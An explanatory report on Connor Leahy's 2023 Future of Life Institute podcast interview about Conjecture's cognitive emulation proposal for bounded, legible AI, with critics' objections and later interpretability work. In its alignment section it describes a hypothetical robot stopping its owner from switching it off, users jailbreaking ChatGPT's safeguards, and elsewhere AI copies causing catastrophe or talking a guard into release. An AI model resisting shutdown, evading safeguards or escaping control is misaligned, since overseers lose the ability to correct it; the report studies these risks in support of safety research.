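# Connor Leahy on cognitive emulation: the 2023 Future of Life Institute Podcast interview

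## What was the interview about, and why did it take place then?

The Future of Life Institute's *Connor Leahy on AGI and Cognitive Emulation* is a 97-minute podcast interview, approximately, released on 13 April 2023. Gus Docker interviews Connor Leahy, then chief executive of the London AI safety company Conjecture. They mainly discuss cognitive emulation (CoEm), the idea of building AI that reasons in humanlike steps people can follow and that stays within limits its builders know in advance. Conjecture offered this as an alternative to training ever stronger systems whose workings nobody understands. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can do.

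The conversation begins with more than sixteen minutes on GPT-4, the language model OpenAI had released a month earlier. Docker and Leahy then spend eleven minutes on "magic" in machine learning, ten on cognitive emulations, ten on machine learning versus explainability, and twelve on whether human data produces human AI. The longest chapter, at nearly 26 minutes, covers analogies for cognitive emulations. They spend about six minutes on the demand for human-like AI, and only the last five or so on aligning superintelligence, AI far more capable than people in nearly every field.

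The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that makes grants, runs public outreach and lobbies governments to reduce large-scale risks from AI, biotechnology, nuclear weapons and climate change. Docker, who has a background in philosophy and computer science, hosts its podcast.

Leahy built language models before he moved into AI safety work. He spent 2023 warning about powerful models being available to everyone, but he had earlier helped to release some. In 2019, while still a student, he put together a setup in his dormitory room to train a model similar to GPT-2, when OpenAI was withholding the full version of its own. The next year he co-founded EleutherAI, a volunteer community that aimed to replicate GPT-3 and release the result for free. Its GPT-J-6B, released in June 2021, was then the largest open-source GPT-3-style model in the world. He co-founded Conjecture in March 2022.

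Events in early 2023 largely explain the interview's timing. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March. Sébastien Bubeck and collaborators had tested it during development and, according to Microsoft Research's *The Physics of AI with Sébastien Bubeck*, reported "sparks" of AGI. Later in March, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI labs to pause the training of anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Leahy signed it. A pause raises the question of what to build instead, and Leahy's company, Conjecture, had proposed an answer in *Cognitive Emulation* (2023), which went online on 25 February, just under seven weeks before the interview.

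Leahy had already appeared in three episodes of the podcast before the April interview. In one of them, the Future of Life Institute's *Connor Leahy on AI Progress, Chimps, Memes, and Markets* (2023), released on 19 January, Docker talked with him about how to define and predict AGI. The second half of the April conversation came out a week after the first, on 20 April, as the Future of Life Institute's *Connor Leahy on the State of AI and Alignment Research* (2023). It deals mostly with rival labs, other people's safety research and public reactions to AI, and returns to cognitive emulation for about a minute and a half. On 19 May another show, The Cognitive Revolution, re-aired the first half as a bonus episode, *Connor Leahy on AGI, GPT-4, and Cognitive Emulation w/ FLI Podcast* (2023).

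The institute's page for the April interview has chapter titles and times but no transcript. This report therefore takes Leahy's arguments from Conjecture's written proposal and a long conversation with the podcaster Spencer Greenberg from 22 June, Clearer Thinking's *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?* (2023). It uses the January transcript for his views on AGI and its arrival.

### How a language model becomes a black box

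Most of Leahy's worries about GPT-4 stem from how engineers build large language models. Such a model takes in text and assigns each word or word fragment in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are adjustable numbers that start out random. GPT-3 had 175 billion of them.

Training sets the numbers. The training program feeds the network a passage from a book or a website, stops at some point, and looks at the probability *p* that the network gave to the word that really came next. The penalty, or loss, is −log *p*. If the network gave the right word a probability of one half, the loss is about 0.7; if it gave one in a hundred, the loss is about 4.6. A standard piece of calculus then shows, for every parameter, which way a tiny nudge would have reduced the loss. The program makes all the nudges at once and moves on to the next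 passage, and it keeps going through hundreds of billions of words or more. Afterwards people write sample answers and rate the model's replies, and further rounds of nudging push the same numbers towards replies that the raters like. Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* has a less reverent summary of the recipe: "big pretrained models + finetuning + RL + other junk." (RL is reinforcement learning, or training by reward.)

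Conjecture calls a system end-to-end when one network goes from raw input to final output and people do not specify the steps in between. Nobody writes down how to do arithmetic, for example, or what a joke is. The proposal uses chess as a contrast. IBM's Deep Blue required a great deal of custom human work, while DeepMind's AlphaZero started with the rules, played against itself, and became far stronger. This success with less human knowledge is a large part of why the industry likes the end-to-end approach.

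The drawback is that the finished network is a black box, a system whose outputs anyone can see but whose internal workings nobody understands. An engineer with access to the model can print out every parameter, but the printout is, as Leahy put it to Greenberg, a list of billions and billions of numbers, and what they mean is an unsolved scientific problem. He said that programmers write ordinary software, whereas neural networks are "more like they're grown". (The image recurs in the Future of Life Institute's *Connor Leahy on Why Humanity Risks Extinction from AGI* (2024), which has a chapter titled "AI is grown, not written".) If ChatGPT produces something bad, no one at OpenAI can find the faulty line and fix it.

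Leahy first told Greenberg that "we have no idea" how these systems work. When Greenberg called that an exaggeration, Leahy revised it to "basically no idea". He said researchers could draw some graphs and trace some vague connections, but could not say why GPT had given a particular answer or how it would behave in a new situation. His evidence, taken from the blogger Scott Alexander, was that OpenAI had tried very hard to stop ChatGPT from saying bad things, and Twitter users had got round the safeguards in two hours. That shows poor control more directly than poor understanding, since people can understand a lock and still fail to stop someone picking it. But the two are connected, because an engineer who cannot find the cause of a behaviour has to fix it by trial and error. Leahy guessed that the world's best physicists would solve the problem in about ten years if they dropped string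 theory and worked on neural networks.

Conjecture uses "Magic", with a capital M, to mean computation that works although nobody knows how. The proposal applies the word to most of modern machine learning, and also to people, since much of human intuition is just as unexplained. Unlike "black box", the term allows for degrees. A program can contain a little Magic in one place that its programmers have marked, or it can be Magic throughout. According to Conjecture, AI companies normally get new abilities by adding more Magic, which they do by applying more computing power to a network that then develops internal procedures nobody can see into.

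This matters even if the system works, Leahy told Docker in January, partly because nobody can tell beforehand what it will be able to do. Researchers had found scaling laws, smooth curves along which a model's loss falls as the model grows. Leahy thought people misread them, because the loss is one number and people want to know whether the model can do a given task. Performance on individual tasks often did not improve smoothly. A model would score almost zero on some kind of reasoning or mathematics, and then a larger one, or the same one after more training, would suddenly manage it. He suggested that the smooth curve is the sum of thousands or millions of S-shaped ones, each flat, then steep, then flat again, and that no theory predicts where on the graph any of them lies. Nobody could predict, for example, that a model would learn a particular task on reaching 74.3 billion parameters.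 He still saw "some value in knowing the loss". Conjecture's proposal adds that users kept discovering abilities and odd failures in GPT-3 long after its release.

### What Leahy made of GPT-4

By January Leahy had seen GPT-4, nearly two months before the public did. He mentioned this to Docker in passing, as an example of inside knowledge that would let him win bets.

Whether such a model counts as AGI depends on the definition. *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* (Bergmann and Downie, 2024) defines it as a system that can match or exceed human cognitive abilities across any task, and notes that academics have not agreed on what would qualify. Leahy called AGI "ultimately a marketing term" and gave a weak and a strong definition. The weak one is a system that can learn any task to human level with a reasonable amount of computing and effort, and he enjoyed arguing that GPT-3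 already met it. The strong one is AI that has whatever humans have and chimpanzees lack. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is not AGI in this strong sense, but a system that invented AlphaFold after encountering the protein problem for the first time would be.

He used the strong version for his forecasts. He thought humanity was two to five insights away from AGI, each about as hard as inventing the transformer, the network design behind the GPT models. He put the chance of AGI at 30 percent within four or five years, 50 percent by 2030 or 2035, and 99 percent by 2100. He gave a 1 percent chance that it had already happened and nobody had noticed. He called this his "joke timeline" and said he had a folk theory of intelligence, not a real one.

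Leahy explained his short timelines by saying that for years he would decide some advance was a long way off, and then it would happen. Around 2019 he concluded that he had come to expect these surprises, and that this was irrational. A theorem of probability requires your belief today to equal the average of the beliefs you expect to hold tomorrow, so if you are sure that the news will push you in one direction, you should already have moved. He therefore made the whole update at once. However, the theorem does not determine how large the update should be, and a run of surprises up to 2019 is only moderate evidence about the next one.

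In June, with GPT-4 out, he told Greenberg that it was extremely smart and yet the "dumbest" system of its kind anyone would build, because it was a first attempt using crude methods. He predicted that every two years would bring at least as much progress as the previous two, and said the burden of proof was on anyone who expected progress to stop. Greenberg objected that people are always announcing the end of the world, and it hasn't ended yet. Leahy replied that anyone who forecasts technology from other people's past mistakes is certain to be wrong the one time it matters. "You'll be right a lot before that," said Greenberg. Both points hold. Past false predictions are a reason to ask for better evidence, but they don't show what GPT-4 can do. Extrapolating from a few years of fast progress provides evidence but not a theory, and Leahy himself said nobody had one.

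Leahy also made a weaker claim, that 99 percent of AI researchers from twenty years earlier would have called GPT-4 AGI if it had been described to them. He had said much the same of GPT-3 in January. The claim can't be tested, and it works only with the looser definition of AGI that he had put aside when making his forecasts.

That spring, the programs people were attaching to GPT-4 alarmed Leahy more than the model itself. One of them, AutoGPT, ran the model in a loop. After the user typed in a goal, the program prompted GPT-4 to break it into steps and choose a first action from a list of tools, such as searching the web, running code or saving a note to memory. It carried out the action, added the result to the model's input and prompted it for the next one. Leahy once told it to do an impressive piece of science, and watched it search for promising fields, settle on cancer research and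 begin looking for papers on a class of compounds. By default the user had to approve every command, but could turn that check off. The ready-made example goal was to make as much money as possible. Leahy thought this version was too incoherent to be dangerous, but he also said he expected the world to end through systems of this type. He gave these opinions in 2023, and newer models have long since overtaken GPT-4.

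### The problem of alignment

That expectation rests on an argument about goals. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend, and Leahy usually illustrates how it can fail with a robot ordered to fetch coffee as fast as possible. The robot breaks through a wall and runs over the cat, and when its owner reaches for the off switch, it stops him. It does this because it compares the outcomes and finds that it can't deliver the coffee if he switches it off. It doesn't need to hate him or fear death. Leahy thinks the same holds for nearly any goal, because energy, knowledge and freedom from interference would help achieve it, and a clever enough system would take them at the expense of anyone in its way.

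Greenberg asked whether a really intelligent machine wouldn't know what its owner had meant. Leahy agreed that it might. He said ChatGPT could already give a decent account of what its makers wanted from it, yet its good behaviour would vanish when a user typed in a jailbreak, a prompt written to get round its training. His question was whether the system cares about what people meant, which is hard to check because the system is a black box. If he were shown all of ChatGPT's numbers and asked whether it was nice, he said, he could only shrug and try it out. He could accept that in a chatbot that sometimes says silly things, but not in a system that acts on the internet, writes code and manipulates people.

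The argument depends on a system that pursues its goal single-mindedly. A language model that predicts text is not obviously such a system, which is why AutoGPT mattered so much to Leahy. Conjecture's stated aim was "predictably boundable systems, not directly aligned AGIs", meaning systems whose builders could say in advance what the systems would be unable to do. It did not offer cognitive emulation as a way to make a machine care.

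## What is a cognitive emulation, and how would one be built?

A cognitive emulation would do intellectual work in roughly the steps a person would take. In June 2023, Leahy still described a complete one as hypothetical. Conjecture wanted a program to be "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess." Deep Blue, which examined around 200 million positions a second, does not meet that standard, and neither does AlphaZero, which learned to judge positions in a way nobody wrote down. A person looks at a few promising moves, imagines the replies and relies on experience. A program that did the same would play at about a person's level, and people would recognise its mistakes.

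One reader of the post, a chess player rated about 1400, saw a problem with this. The player looked no further ahead than as a beginner, and had heard that grandmasters don't really look deeper either. Most of the player's skill came from an opaque intuition built up over many puzzles and games. AlphaZero seemed to this reader to play the way people do. If that is right, human skill at chess is mostly Magic, and a faithful copy would include the Magic. Conjecture had already granted that much human intuition is Magic, and planned to use few opaque parts and to know where they are.

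### Five principles

Conjecture wanted to copy the logic of thought, not simulate neurons. It said this was close to what computer scientists usually mean by emulation. An emulator for an old games console, for instance, lets a laptop run the console's games without reproducing its circuits. Similarly, a part of a CoEm could run on a neural network or on ordinary code, as long as it produced what a human mind would logically produce and did not "leak", meaning that it had no odd background behaviour that nobody had accounted for. For example, a component meant to summarise customer complaints would leak if it had also learned to soften the ones from big clients without its users realising.

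The next principle is to use as little Magic as possible and to record where it is used. Conjecture compared this with Rust, a programming language that by default protects programmers from unsafe uses of memory, a common cause of crashes and security holes. Programmers must put code that Rust's compiler can't check in a block marked "unsafe", so someone hunting for a memory bug knows where to look first. The comparison is helpful, but it makes the proposal look a little better than it is. Rust's compiler enforces the rule by rejecting such code outside a marked block, and Conjecture described nothing that would do the same for Magic. A programmer can also read an unsafe block line by line, but labeling a language model as Magic doesn't make its billions of numbers readable.

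Conjecture hoped that understanding the parts of a CoEm would let its builders predict what the whole could do, so that it could not develop dangerous abilities unnoticed. In March 2023, three readers who had spent a few hours on the proposal published a list of questions about it, and they doubted that understanding the parts would make such predictions possible. They argued that neuroscientists who fully understood a two-year-old's brain could say what the child can do now, but not necessarily what the same brain will be able to do at thirty. One of them added that people and advanced AIs are both general-purpose computers, so what matters is how fast their error rates fall with practice, which seems about as hard to predict for a system people understand as for any other. This objection is strongest against a system that keeps learning. If a CoEm gains an ability only when somebody adds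 a component, its builders at least know when that happens, though they still have to work out what the new component can do in combination with the old ones.

The fourth principle is to stay within the human range. People have long experience of organising other people, and Conjecture argued that laws and institutions implicitly rely on everyone involved having roughly human abilities. It therefore proposed a test in which CoEms should be able to replace the people in any arrangement without breaking it or drastically changing how it behaves. If one clerk in a firm prepares payments and another approves them, a CoEm should be able to do either job. Conjecture thought the test would separate real CoEms from "slightly fancier unaligned AGI".

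*A couple of questions about Conjecture's Cognitive Emulation*, posted two days before the podcast interview, challenges this on grounds of speed. A person may need hours to write a text and a week to answer an email, while a CoEm would probably need seconds. The post compares this to radio, which upset institutions without making anyone cleverer, by letting propagandists address millions of people instead of dozens or hundreds. Leahy conceded part of the point in his June interview with Clearer Thinking. He had described CoEms as no smarter than humans, but when Greenberg pressed him, he dropped that wording and said they would solve problems the way humans do. He expected them to outdo people in some respects, since they don't sleep or have emotional problems. So a CoEm at full speed would fail a strict version of the test. Builders could slow it down. A commenter on the February post had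 heard someone at Conjecture describe a system that was safe to run at human speed, and replied that you can already get one human at human speed by hiring someone.

Finally, a CoEm should be retargetable, meaning that its user can give it many different jobs. Conjecture observed that people are "sorta, kinda, sometimes, corrigible-ish", where corrigible means willing to be corrected, redirected or switched off. For example, employers can pay workers to do many kinds of task, and speedrunners put huge effort into the fairly arbitrary goal of finishing video games as fast as possible. Conjecture expected this flexibility to come naturally with humanlike thinking, and expected to be able to leave out most emotions, values and desires. Leahy told Greenberg that a CoEm is something like an extra layer of brain, with the user supplying the will, and not an agent or a person in a box. It should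 give its user the equivalent of a thousand extra minds of human ability, rather than one mind a thousand times smarter. A CoEm couldn't invent any technology that John von Neumann couldn't have invented.

This fits awkwardly with the swap test. Conjecture acknowledged in a footnote that social rules also depend on people's emotional, cultural and self-preserving limits. The clerk who approves payments may be honest partly out of fear of prison. A CoEm without fear or conscience would not be equivalent to the clerk, even if it did the bookkeeping in a humanlike way.

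### How it differs from copying a brain

Cognitive emulation is easily confused, because of its name, with whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of a particular person's brain, copied from its physical structure. The economist Robin Hanson calls such copies "ems". People who think ems would be safe reason that if the scan and simulation are accurate, the copy will act as the original person would, and they already know what that person is like. But the em itself is a black box whose workings are as hard to understand as any brain's.

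A CoEm has no original person to compare it with, so trust has to come from the finished system, which Conjecture wanted people to be able to understand. You would test a CoEm by examining its internals and following its reasoning, whereas you would test an em by comparing its behaviour with the original person's. An unexplained component would leave a gap in the safety case for a CoEm, although such components are normal in an em.

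Some readers still conflated the ideas. One treated CoEms as a form of "brain-like AGI" and feared they would take 10 to 15 years to build. Another asked how the work would differ from theoretical neuroscience. The February post allowed these readings because it described a CoEm's properties but not its parts.

### Parts, workflows and a person in the loop

Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (July 2023) describes how to build such a system. Builders would take a task that people already do and write out the reasoning as an explicit workflow. They would split the workflow into components and use the most specific tool that could do each one's job. They would use language models sparingly and train them for particular, predictable tasks. Finished components would go into libraries of "AI macros", which are stored series of steps that a user can run again. For a new task,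 a person would work with the system to build any missing components. Users could read the workflow and edit it when it went wrong.

Conjecture also said it would avoid models that get bigger without limit, autonomous agents or swarms of them, and big black boxes. It would not use gradient descent, which trains neural networks through small adjustments, to train a complete policy, meaning a rule that takes a system all the way from a situation to an action. If it did, a process nobody understands would set the system's goals. On the "default" path that Conjecture was arguing against, developers train the smartest and most general model they can as a central brain, build agents on top of it, and expand its access to tools and the outside world.

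Leahy stressed to Greenberg that CoEms are "systems, not models", and to explain the difference he gave the example of a user who can't code and asks for a program. GPT-4 will write one and explain it on request. But if the user deletes the explanation and asks again, GPT-4 may give a completely different one, because nothing guarantees that the explanation is connected to the computation that produced the code. A CoEm would deliver the program with a record of the steps that actually led to it. The user could "double-click" on any step to see what fact or inference it rested on.

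Leahy thought this was possible because human engineering already works that way. He doesn't fully know how his own computer works, but an engineer at Apple could show him the blueprint of the processor, and he could read a book on transistor physics. Thousands of people had to explain their parts of the machine to one another, so no part can require more than human understanding. Greenberg pointed out that scientists often follow hunches they can't explain, and spell out their reasoning only when they have to defend the result. Leahy largely agreed. He guessed that reproducing intuition cleanly would take 50 years of research, and proposed using language models in its place. A user double-clicking on the steps will therefore eventually reach a call to a language model, and won't be able to see why the model gave that answer.

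An invented example shows what the design would gain. A company wants to know which of its supplier contracts are about to renew automatically, and its system reviews each one in ten steps:

1. Open the file.
2. Extract the text.
3. Split it into clauses.
4. Ask a language model to pick out the renewal clause.
5. Check that the chosen words really occur in the contract.
6. Ask a language model for the notice period.
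7. Calculate the deadline.
8. Compare it with today's date.
9. Save a record.
10. Send urgent cases to a manager.

Ordinary code does eight of these, and we can assume it never fails. If each of the two model calls is right 95 percent of the time and their errors are independent, the whole review is right about 90 percent of the time (0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025), so nearly a hundred reviews in a batch of a thousand contracts will be wrong.

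Using models sparingly makes the process much more reliable. If all ten steps were model calls that were each right 95 percent of the time, the whole process would be right only about 60 percent of the time (0.95¹⁰). The record helps too, because a manager who notices a wrong deadline has only two steps to suspect. But the design shows where errors can enter without removing them. Step 5 will catch a clause that the model made up, but if the model picks the wrong real clause, the error will pass through and the code that follows will run correctly but produce a wrong deadline.

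The errors may not be independent either, since a badly scanned contract could cause errors in both calls. This hardly matters with two calls, because the accuracy has to lie between 90 and 95 percent however the errors are related, but with ten calls it could be anywhere from 50 to 95 percent.

### The missing method

Checking contracts is easy to break into steps, but the proposal was about science and engineering, and people outside Conjecture could not tell how the company would write down the reasoning for those. In the comments on Conjecture's February 2023 post, one reader asked for a concrete research path. Another guessed that the plan was to take language models apart piece by piece, leaving less and less Magic. A blunter reader said the proposal "sounds like a wish to me, not like a research agenda", and added that if people knew how to make humanlike systems without Magic, there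 would not be much of an alignment problem.

The three readers who published their questions in March asked what building blocks Conjecture would use and what past work had produced powerful systems that people could understand. They also asked for an example of an experiment. They suspected that minimising Magic was the important principle, but found it barely explained. Conjecture had named some forerunners, including the interpretability researcher Chris Olah and the research organisation Ought, but had not said which idea came from whom. The readers' complaint was fair, because a researcher can use "minimise Magic" to judge a finished system but not to decide what to try first.

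Conjecture had said it was withholding the technical details because most other developers were racing to build AI that was as powerful and general as possible. One commenter couldn't see why anyone would hide a method for controlling powerful AI. Leahy's comments to Clearer Thinking suggest a reason. He expected any such system to be very useful but brittle, and thought that breaking its safety guarantees would often make it stronger. Publishing the method could therefore help the developers Conjecture was worried about. This is a coherent case for secrecy, but it gives outsiders no reason to believe that a workable method exists.

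Twenty-one months later, Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, another of Conjecture's founders, gave a much longer answer in *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* (2024). They set out five phases, starting with better infrastructure and a programming language, CTAC, that mixes ordinary instructions with calls to language models. To cover more tasks, they took inspiration from Voyager, a system in which GPT-4 plays Minecraft by writing short programs called skills. New skills can reuse old ones, so the system stores what it learns in code that people can read. People could review the code before it runs, pause it while it is running, or go through the record afterwards. But Leahy and Alfour also saw that such a library can fill up with overly specific skills. Voyager wrote a sensible "craftChest" but later added "mineFiveCoalOresV2".

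The fourth phase deals with the Magic inside the language models. Conjecture proposed to teach a model selected pieces of knowledge, check how each one affected the rest, and undo any change with unwanted results. Ideally it would start with an "Empty Language Model", which has learned patterns but no facts. Conjecture couldn't afford to build one, so it worked on adjusting existing models.

Cognitive emulation itself comes last in the roadmap. Leahy and Alfour wrote that what human cognition is and how to achieve it "will have to wait for another day." As a milestone, they suggested turning the proof-finding tricks that mathematicians mostly pass on by word of mouth into something software can reuse. Leahy told a reader of the roadmap that he was most confident in the first three phases. He also said that computer science has no theory of which problems need neural networks and which need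 ordinary code, so the practical approach was to use as much ordinary code as possible and keep tight bounds on the neural parts.

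## Would a humanlike system be safer than a black box?

Leahy's case for safety asks only that CoEms be limited and familiar, not that they be good. Assembled from Conjecture's February proposal, it goes like this:

1. Nobody can predict what a larger black box will be able to do, so a system can pass from harmless to dangerous without anyone noticing.
2. Laws and institutions work because the people they govern have roughly human abilities. They offer little protection against anything far outside that range.
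3. If builders understand a system well enough to hold it at human level, it will fail in ways people recognise, and existing safeguards will still work on it.
4. Systems like that could speed up the research needed to align superintelligence.

Developers should therefore build the bounded systems first and use them to get ready for stronger ones.

Conjecture saw a benefit in humanlike systems because people know a good deal about when human thinking works tolerably well. In a footnote, it denied that humans are "inherently aligned" and said it would not expect a human mind to stay sane through 100,000 years of rewriting itself. Kristian Freed explained this benefit more clearly in *A response to Conjecture's CoEm proposal*, which came out eleven days after the podcast interview. Freed wrote that proving one person safe is no easier than proving a large model safe, but that we have much better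 evidence about how people cause harm and how much they can cause.

None of this protects anyone from a malicious or negligent user, who Conjecture said could still ruin everything. Conjecture said it was trying to get from "everything blows up always" to "it is possible to not blow things up". In the Clearer Thinking interview, Leahy said that if you ask an aligned system to shoot you in the foot, it refuses and brings you flowers, whereas a CoEm takes off your whole leg.

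He made the same concession to Docker in April, in passages that Freed quotes. Leahy wanted a system that wouldn't kill you if "a responsible user" followed the exact protocol. He also expected that a CoEm could be made superhumanly intelligent simply by "changing variables", after which "you die". The bound is therefore more a removable restriction than an inherent limit on the system's abilities. Conjecture partly admitted this in another footnote, where it corrected its claim that CoEms limit what a system can become, saying instead that they "allow the user to limit" it.

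Freed wondered how such a system could run a company, one of the uses Leahy had mentioned, more safely than a black box. A CoEm locked in a vault looks the same from the outside as a black box would, and the public has to take its safety on trust. The best reply is that an inspector could read the record of a CoEm's reasoning, which would be a real advantage if the inspector were given access.

### Does human text produce human reasoning?

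One chapter of the April interview is titled "Human data = human AI?" Language models learn from text that people wrote and sound like people. If they also picked up human habits of thought, GPT-4 would already have been much of the way to a CoEm.

Leahy told Greenberg that CoEms are not big neural networks trained on human data. He expected such networks to learn "alien leaps of logic" unless their builders prevented it. This could happen because the training loss depends only on the probability that the network gave to the next word. Two networks that always give the same probabilities get the same loss, even if one works them out as a person would and the other in a way nobody would recognise. Anything that favours the human way has to come from somewhere else, such as the network's design.

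The network's task also differs from the writer's. Suppose a textbook prints a very long number followed by its two prime factors. The author chose the primes and multiplied them, which is easy. The network gets the product first, so to predict the factors it would have to find them, which can be extremely hard. Similarly, a scientist writing a lab report copies a reading from an instrument, but the network would have to work out the reading without seeing the instrument. No person has ever had to predict everything that people write, and doing it perfectly would take far more than human ability.

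However, language models often do better on hard problems when they first write out steps like those a person would write. To that extent, their ability depends on imitating human reasoning, and anyone can read the steps. But a model can also reason without writing anything down, and the steps it writes may not be the ones that led to its answer.

Human data may not be necessary for humanlike concepts, either. AlphaZero learned chess without seeing any human games. *ASoT Natural Abstractions and AlphaZero* discusses a study in which researchers fitted simple formulas, called linear probes, to the numbers inside the network. The aim was to read off the features that Stockfish, a conventional chess program, uses to judge a position. AlphaZero had learned fairly understandable concepts, presumably because they are useful for winning at chess. This is weak evidence against the idea that black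 boxes are entirely alien. However, a probe shows only that the information is there, and AlphaZero could still be using it in a way no human player would.

### What researchers can now see inside a model

Leahy said in 2023 that people had "basically no idea" how neural networks work. At the end of 2025, Anthropic still introduced its interpretability research, which studies what goes on inside models, by saying that "nobody really knows how they work internally".

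Earlier that year, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) had set out the field's unsolved problems. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, a co-author, said in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, that his team had moved to "a more pragmatic vision", with tasks that are relevant to AI safety and that researchers can test on today's models. Both fit Leahy's view that the science was still primitive.

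Attempts to translate a model's internal activity into text count somewhat against Leahy's view. In a method Anthropic published in December 2025, researchers train language models to answer questions in ordinary language about their own activations, the numbers that pass through a network as it works. Leahy could object that the translator is also a neural network, and that its answers are no more guaranteed to be right than GPT-4's explanations of its own code. Still, researchers can test a translator on models in which they have planted something to find, which makes its answers much more useful than no explanation.

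Other work concerns the network's parts. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, so it is hard to say what the neuron is for. *What is Conjecture's research agenda?* lists a paper in which Conjecture proposed using "polytopes", many-sided regions in the space of the network's possible activity, instead of neurons as the basic unit of analysis, to reduce this mixing. Dan Balsam, chief technology officer of the interpretability company Goodfire, doubts that any single tool will explain a whole model. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, he says the layers that contain most of the neurons are already fairly tractable, but he expects researchers to need different tools for attention, the part that moves information between words.

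If Balsam is right about those layers, "basically no idea" is now too strong. But knowing what each neuron does is still far from knowing what millions of them will do together. Supporters of CoEm can't rely much on that gap in their argument, because critics had pointed to a similar gap between understanding a CoEm's parts and understanding the whole system.

All this work also concerns existing models. Leahy's premise was about the next model, and none of these methods would let anyone predict what it will be able to do. His premise therefore stands, although researchers now understand a little of what happens inside existing models. Better interpretability would also help with CoEms, since they contain language models.

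### Can expert skill be explained?

The interview's chapter on machine learning versus explainability raises a difficulty for any system that has to show its reasoning. *Limits to Legibility* explains it using AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. AlphaGo could show the sequences of moves it had considered, but not how its network judged the positions, which was more important. Similarly, a person's mastery of a field often consists of a well-trained black box in their head, with explicit reasoning on top.

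Leahy replied to Greenberg that people can't pass their intuition on to colleagues. He thinks intuition is a huge number of tiny rules of thumb that work on many variables at once, and that people have to put it into language, which can carry very little of it. People can hold about seven things in short-term memory, and they reach for paper when a sum has more than five digits. So any method that thousands of scientists use together must be simple. He contrasted this with an imaginary species whose children inherit all their parents' memories, and which could therefore do science by leaps that nobody could teach. He also thought people overrate intuition because they worship geniuses, when most of the work happens on paper and in institutions.

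I find this convincing as an account of how scientists justify a result, but less so as an account of how they find one. A grandmaster can help a pupil understand why a move is good, but the pupil still won't find the next one. Leahy was willing to leave the opaque steps to language models, but his communication argument doesn't establish how much of the skill depends on those steps.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) developed a way to extract new chess concepts from AlphaZero, aiming to improve the play of human experts. They found evidence that the network encodes chess knowledge that people lack. This helps Leahy in one way, because it shows that some opaque skill can be explained. But the researchers started with a finished black box and explained parts of it later, while Conjecture wanted to build systems that people could understand from the start.

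### Are people a good standard of safety?

Conjecture wrote that humanity has a lot of experience building systems that are beneficial and safe at human levels of ability. Wei Dai, one of the first to comment, replied "What?" and argued that we don't know how to build a corporation, or an economy, whose most powerful leaders don't race one another to build AI, and that even organisations devoted to AI safety behave unsafely. Wei Dai quoted Conjecture's own complaint about other developers as an example.

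Another reader answered that since Victorian times, food companies have stopped knowingly and routinely putting poison in food, and medicine has come to do more good than harm. That reader wasn't sure how much this helped, and neither am I. Those institutions improved over generations, after many people had been hurt.

A commenter with a background in neuroscience had a better reply. Unlike a clerk's employer, the builders of a CoEm could inspect and edit its internals, wipe its memory, restore an earlier version and run it through test scenarios many thousands of times. Developers can also copy, reset and retest an ordinary language model, so the extra benefit of a CoEm would be that its builders knew what to edit.

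People's goals are also hard to change. *Questions about Conjecure’s CoEm proposal* asks how you would change the goals of a neighbour as intelligent and powerful as you. Usually you can only change the neighbour's incentives. Conjecture could reply that it wanted a system with few desires of its own, so there would be little to change.

That reply reveals a problem with the human standard. Greenberg asked Leahy why an AI would wreck the world for money or paperclips when a person running a paperclip factory wouldn't. Leahy replied that most people don't try very hard. A friend of his compares them to wind-up toys that take a certain number of steps and stop. People put some effort into a career or finding a girlfriend, then settle for what they have. He expected AI systems to be more like speedrunners, because nobody would bother to make them lazy or tired. Yet Conjecture had cited speedrunners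 as an example of useful human flexibility, and it planned to leave most emotions out of its CoEms. A CoEm would therefore lack one of the traits that, by Leahy's account, keep people from being dangerous. He can answer that a CoEm is not an agent and has no goal to pursue too far, but then its safety would come much more from its lack of goals than from its resemblance to humans.

### Copies, speed and the upper limit

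The same is true of the number of minds. Leahy promised the user of a CoEm something like a thousand extra minds. Earlier in the Clearer Thinking interview, he had asked Greenberg to imagine a thousand merciless copies of a system as clever as John von Neumann, thinking ten times as fast as a person and under orders to make as much money as possible. He thought they could probably destroy the world, or at least start a third world war. Together they would do 10,000 years of thinking in a year, which puts the group above human level even though each copy is at it. Again, the thousand dangerous minds differ from the thousand helpful ones only in that somebody gave them a goal and let them pursue it.

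*A couple of questions about Conjecture's Cognitive Emulation*, by Igor Ivanov, gives an example of how speed alone could upset a society. Many people in an authoritarian country may want to remove the ruler, and the police couldn't handle all of them at once. But a big protest usually has to grow from a small one, which the police can break up while word is still spreading. If CoEms could coordinate much faster than people, the delay that protects the regime would disappear. Ivanov expected the example to be wrong in its details and said the effect might even be good. His worry was that societies depend on human limits that nobody has noticed or written down, so builders can't keep a system within them. He also thought any AGI would change society severely, but that CoEms might do it more gently than the alternatives.

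Builders could respond by limiting how many CoEms run and how fast. This is a sensible precaution and is easier to check than a system's intentions, but it would also remove much of the reason for having them.

Another commenter pointed out that nobody knows the upper limit of human ability. People were bad at arithmetic until they invented positional notation, in which a digit stands for units, tens or hundreds depending on its place, and then became surprisingly good at it. If you looked inside Einstein's mind without knowing any classical mechanics, you would understand nothing. The commenter added that human abilities include talking a guard into letting you out.

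Leahy's best defence is that he was limiting how a CoEm works, not what it can produce. If a CoEm invented a new technique, its record would show the technique as steps a person could follow, just as a student can learn positional notation. But a reader would still have to notice in time that the steps were dangerous. His rule that a CoEm can't invent anything von Neumann couldn't have invented doesn't add much safety either, since von Neumann worked on the atomic bomb.

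### Using CoEms to align superintelligence

The last step in Conjecture's plan was to use bounded systems on the problems it couldn't solve itself. It hoped these systems would greatly speed up work on epistemology, the study of how we know things, and on formal alignment methods that would apply to superintelligence. One reader thought this sounded like building aligned AI in order to align AI.

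The plan isn't circular in that simple way. Conjecture considered bounding a system far easier than aligning one, and you can get useful research out of a system that doesn't share your values if you can check its work. Freed pointed out in another context that checking a proof is often much easier than finding it.

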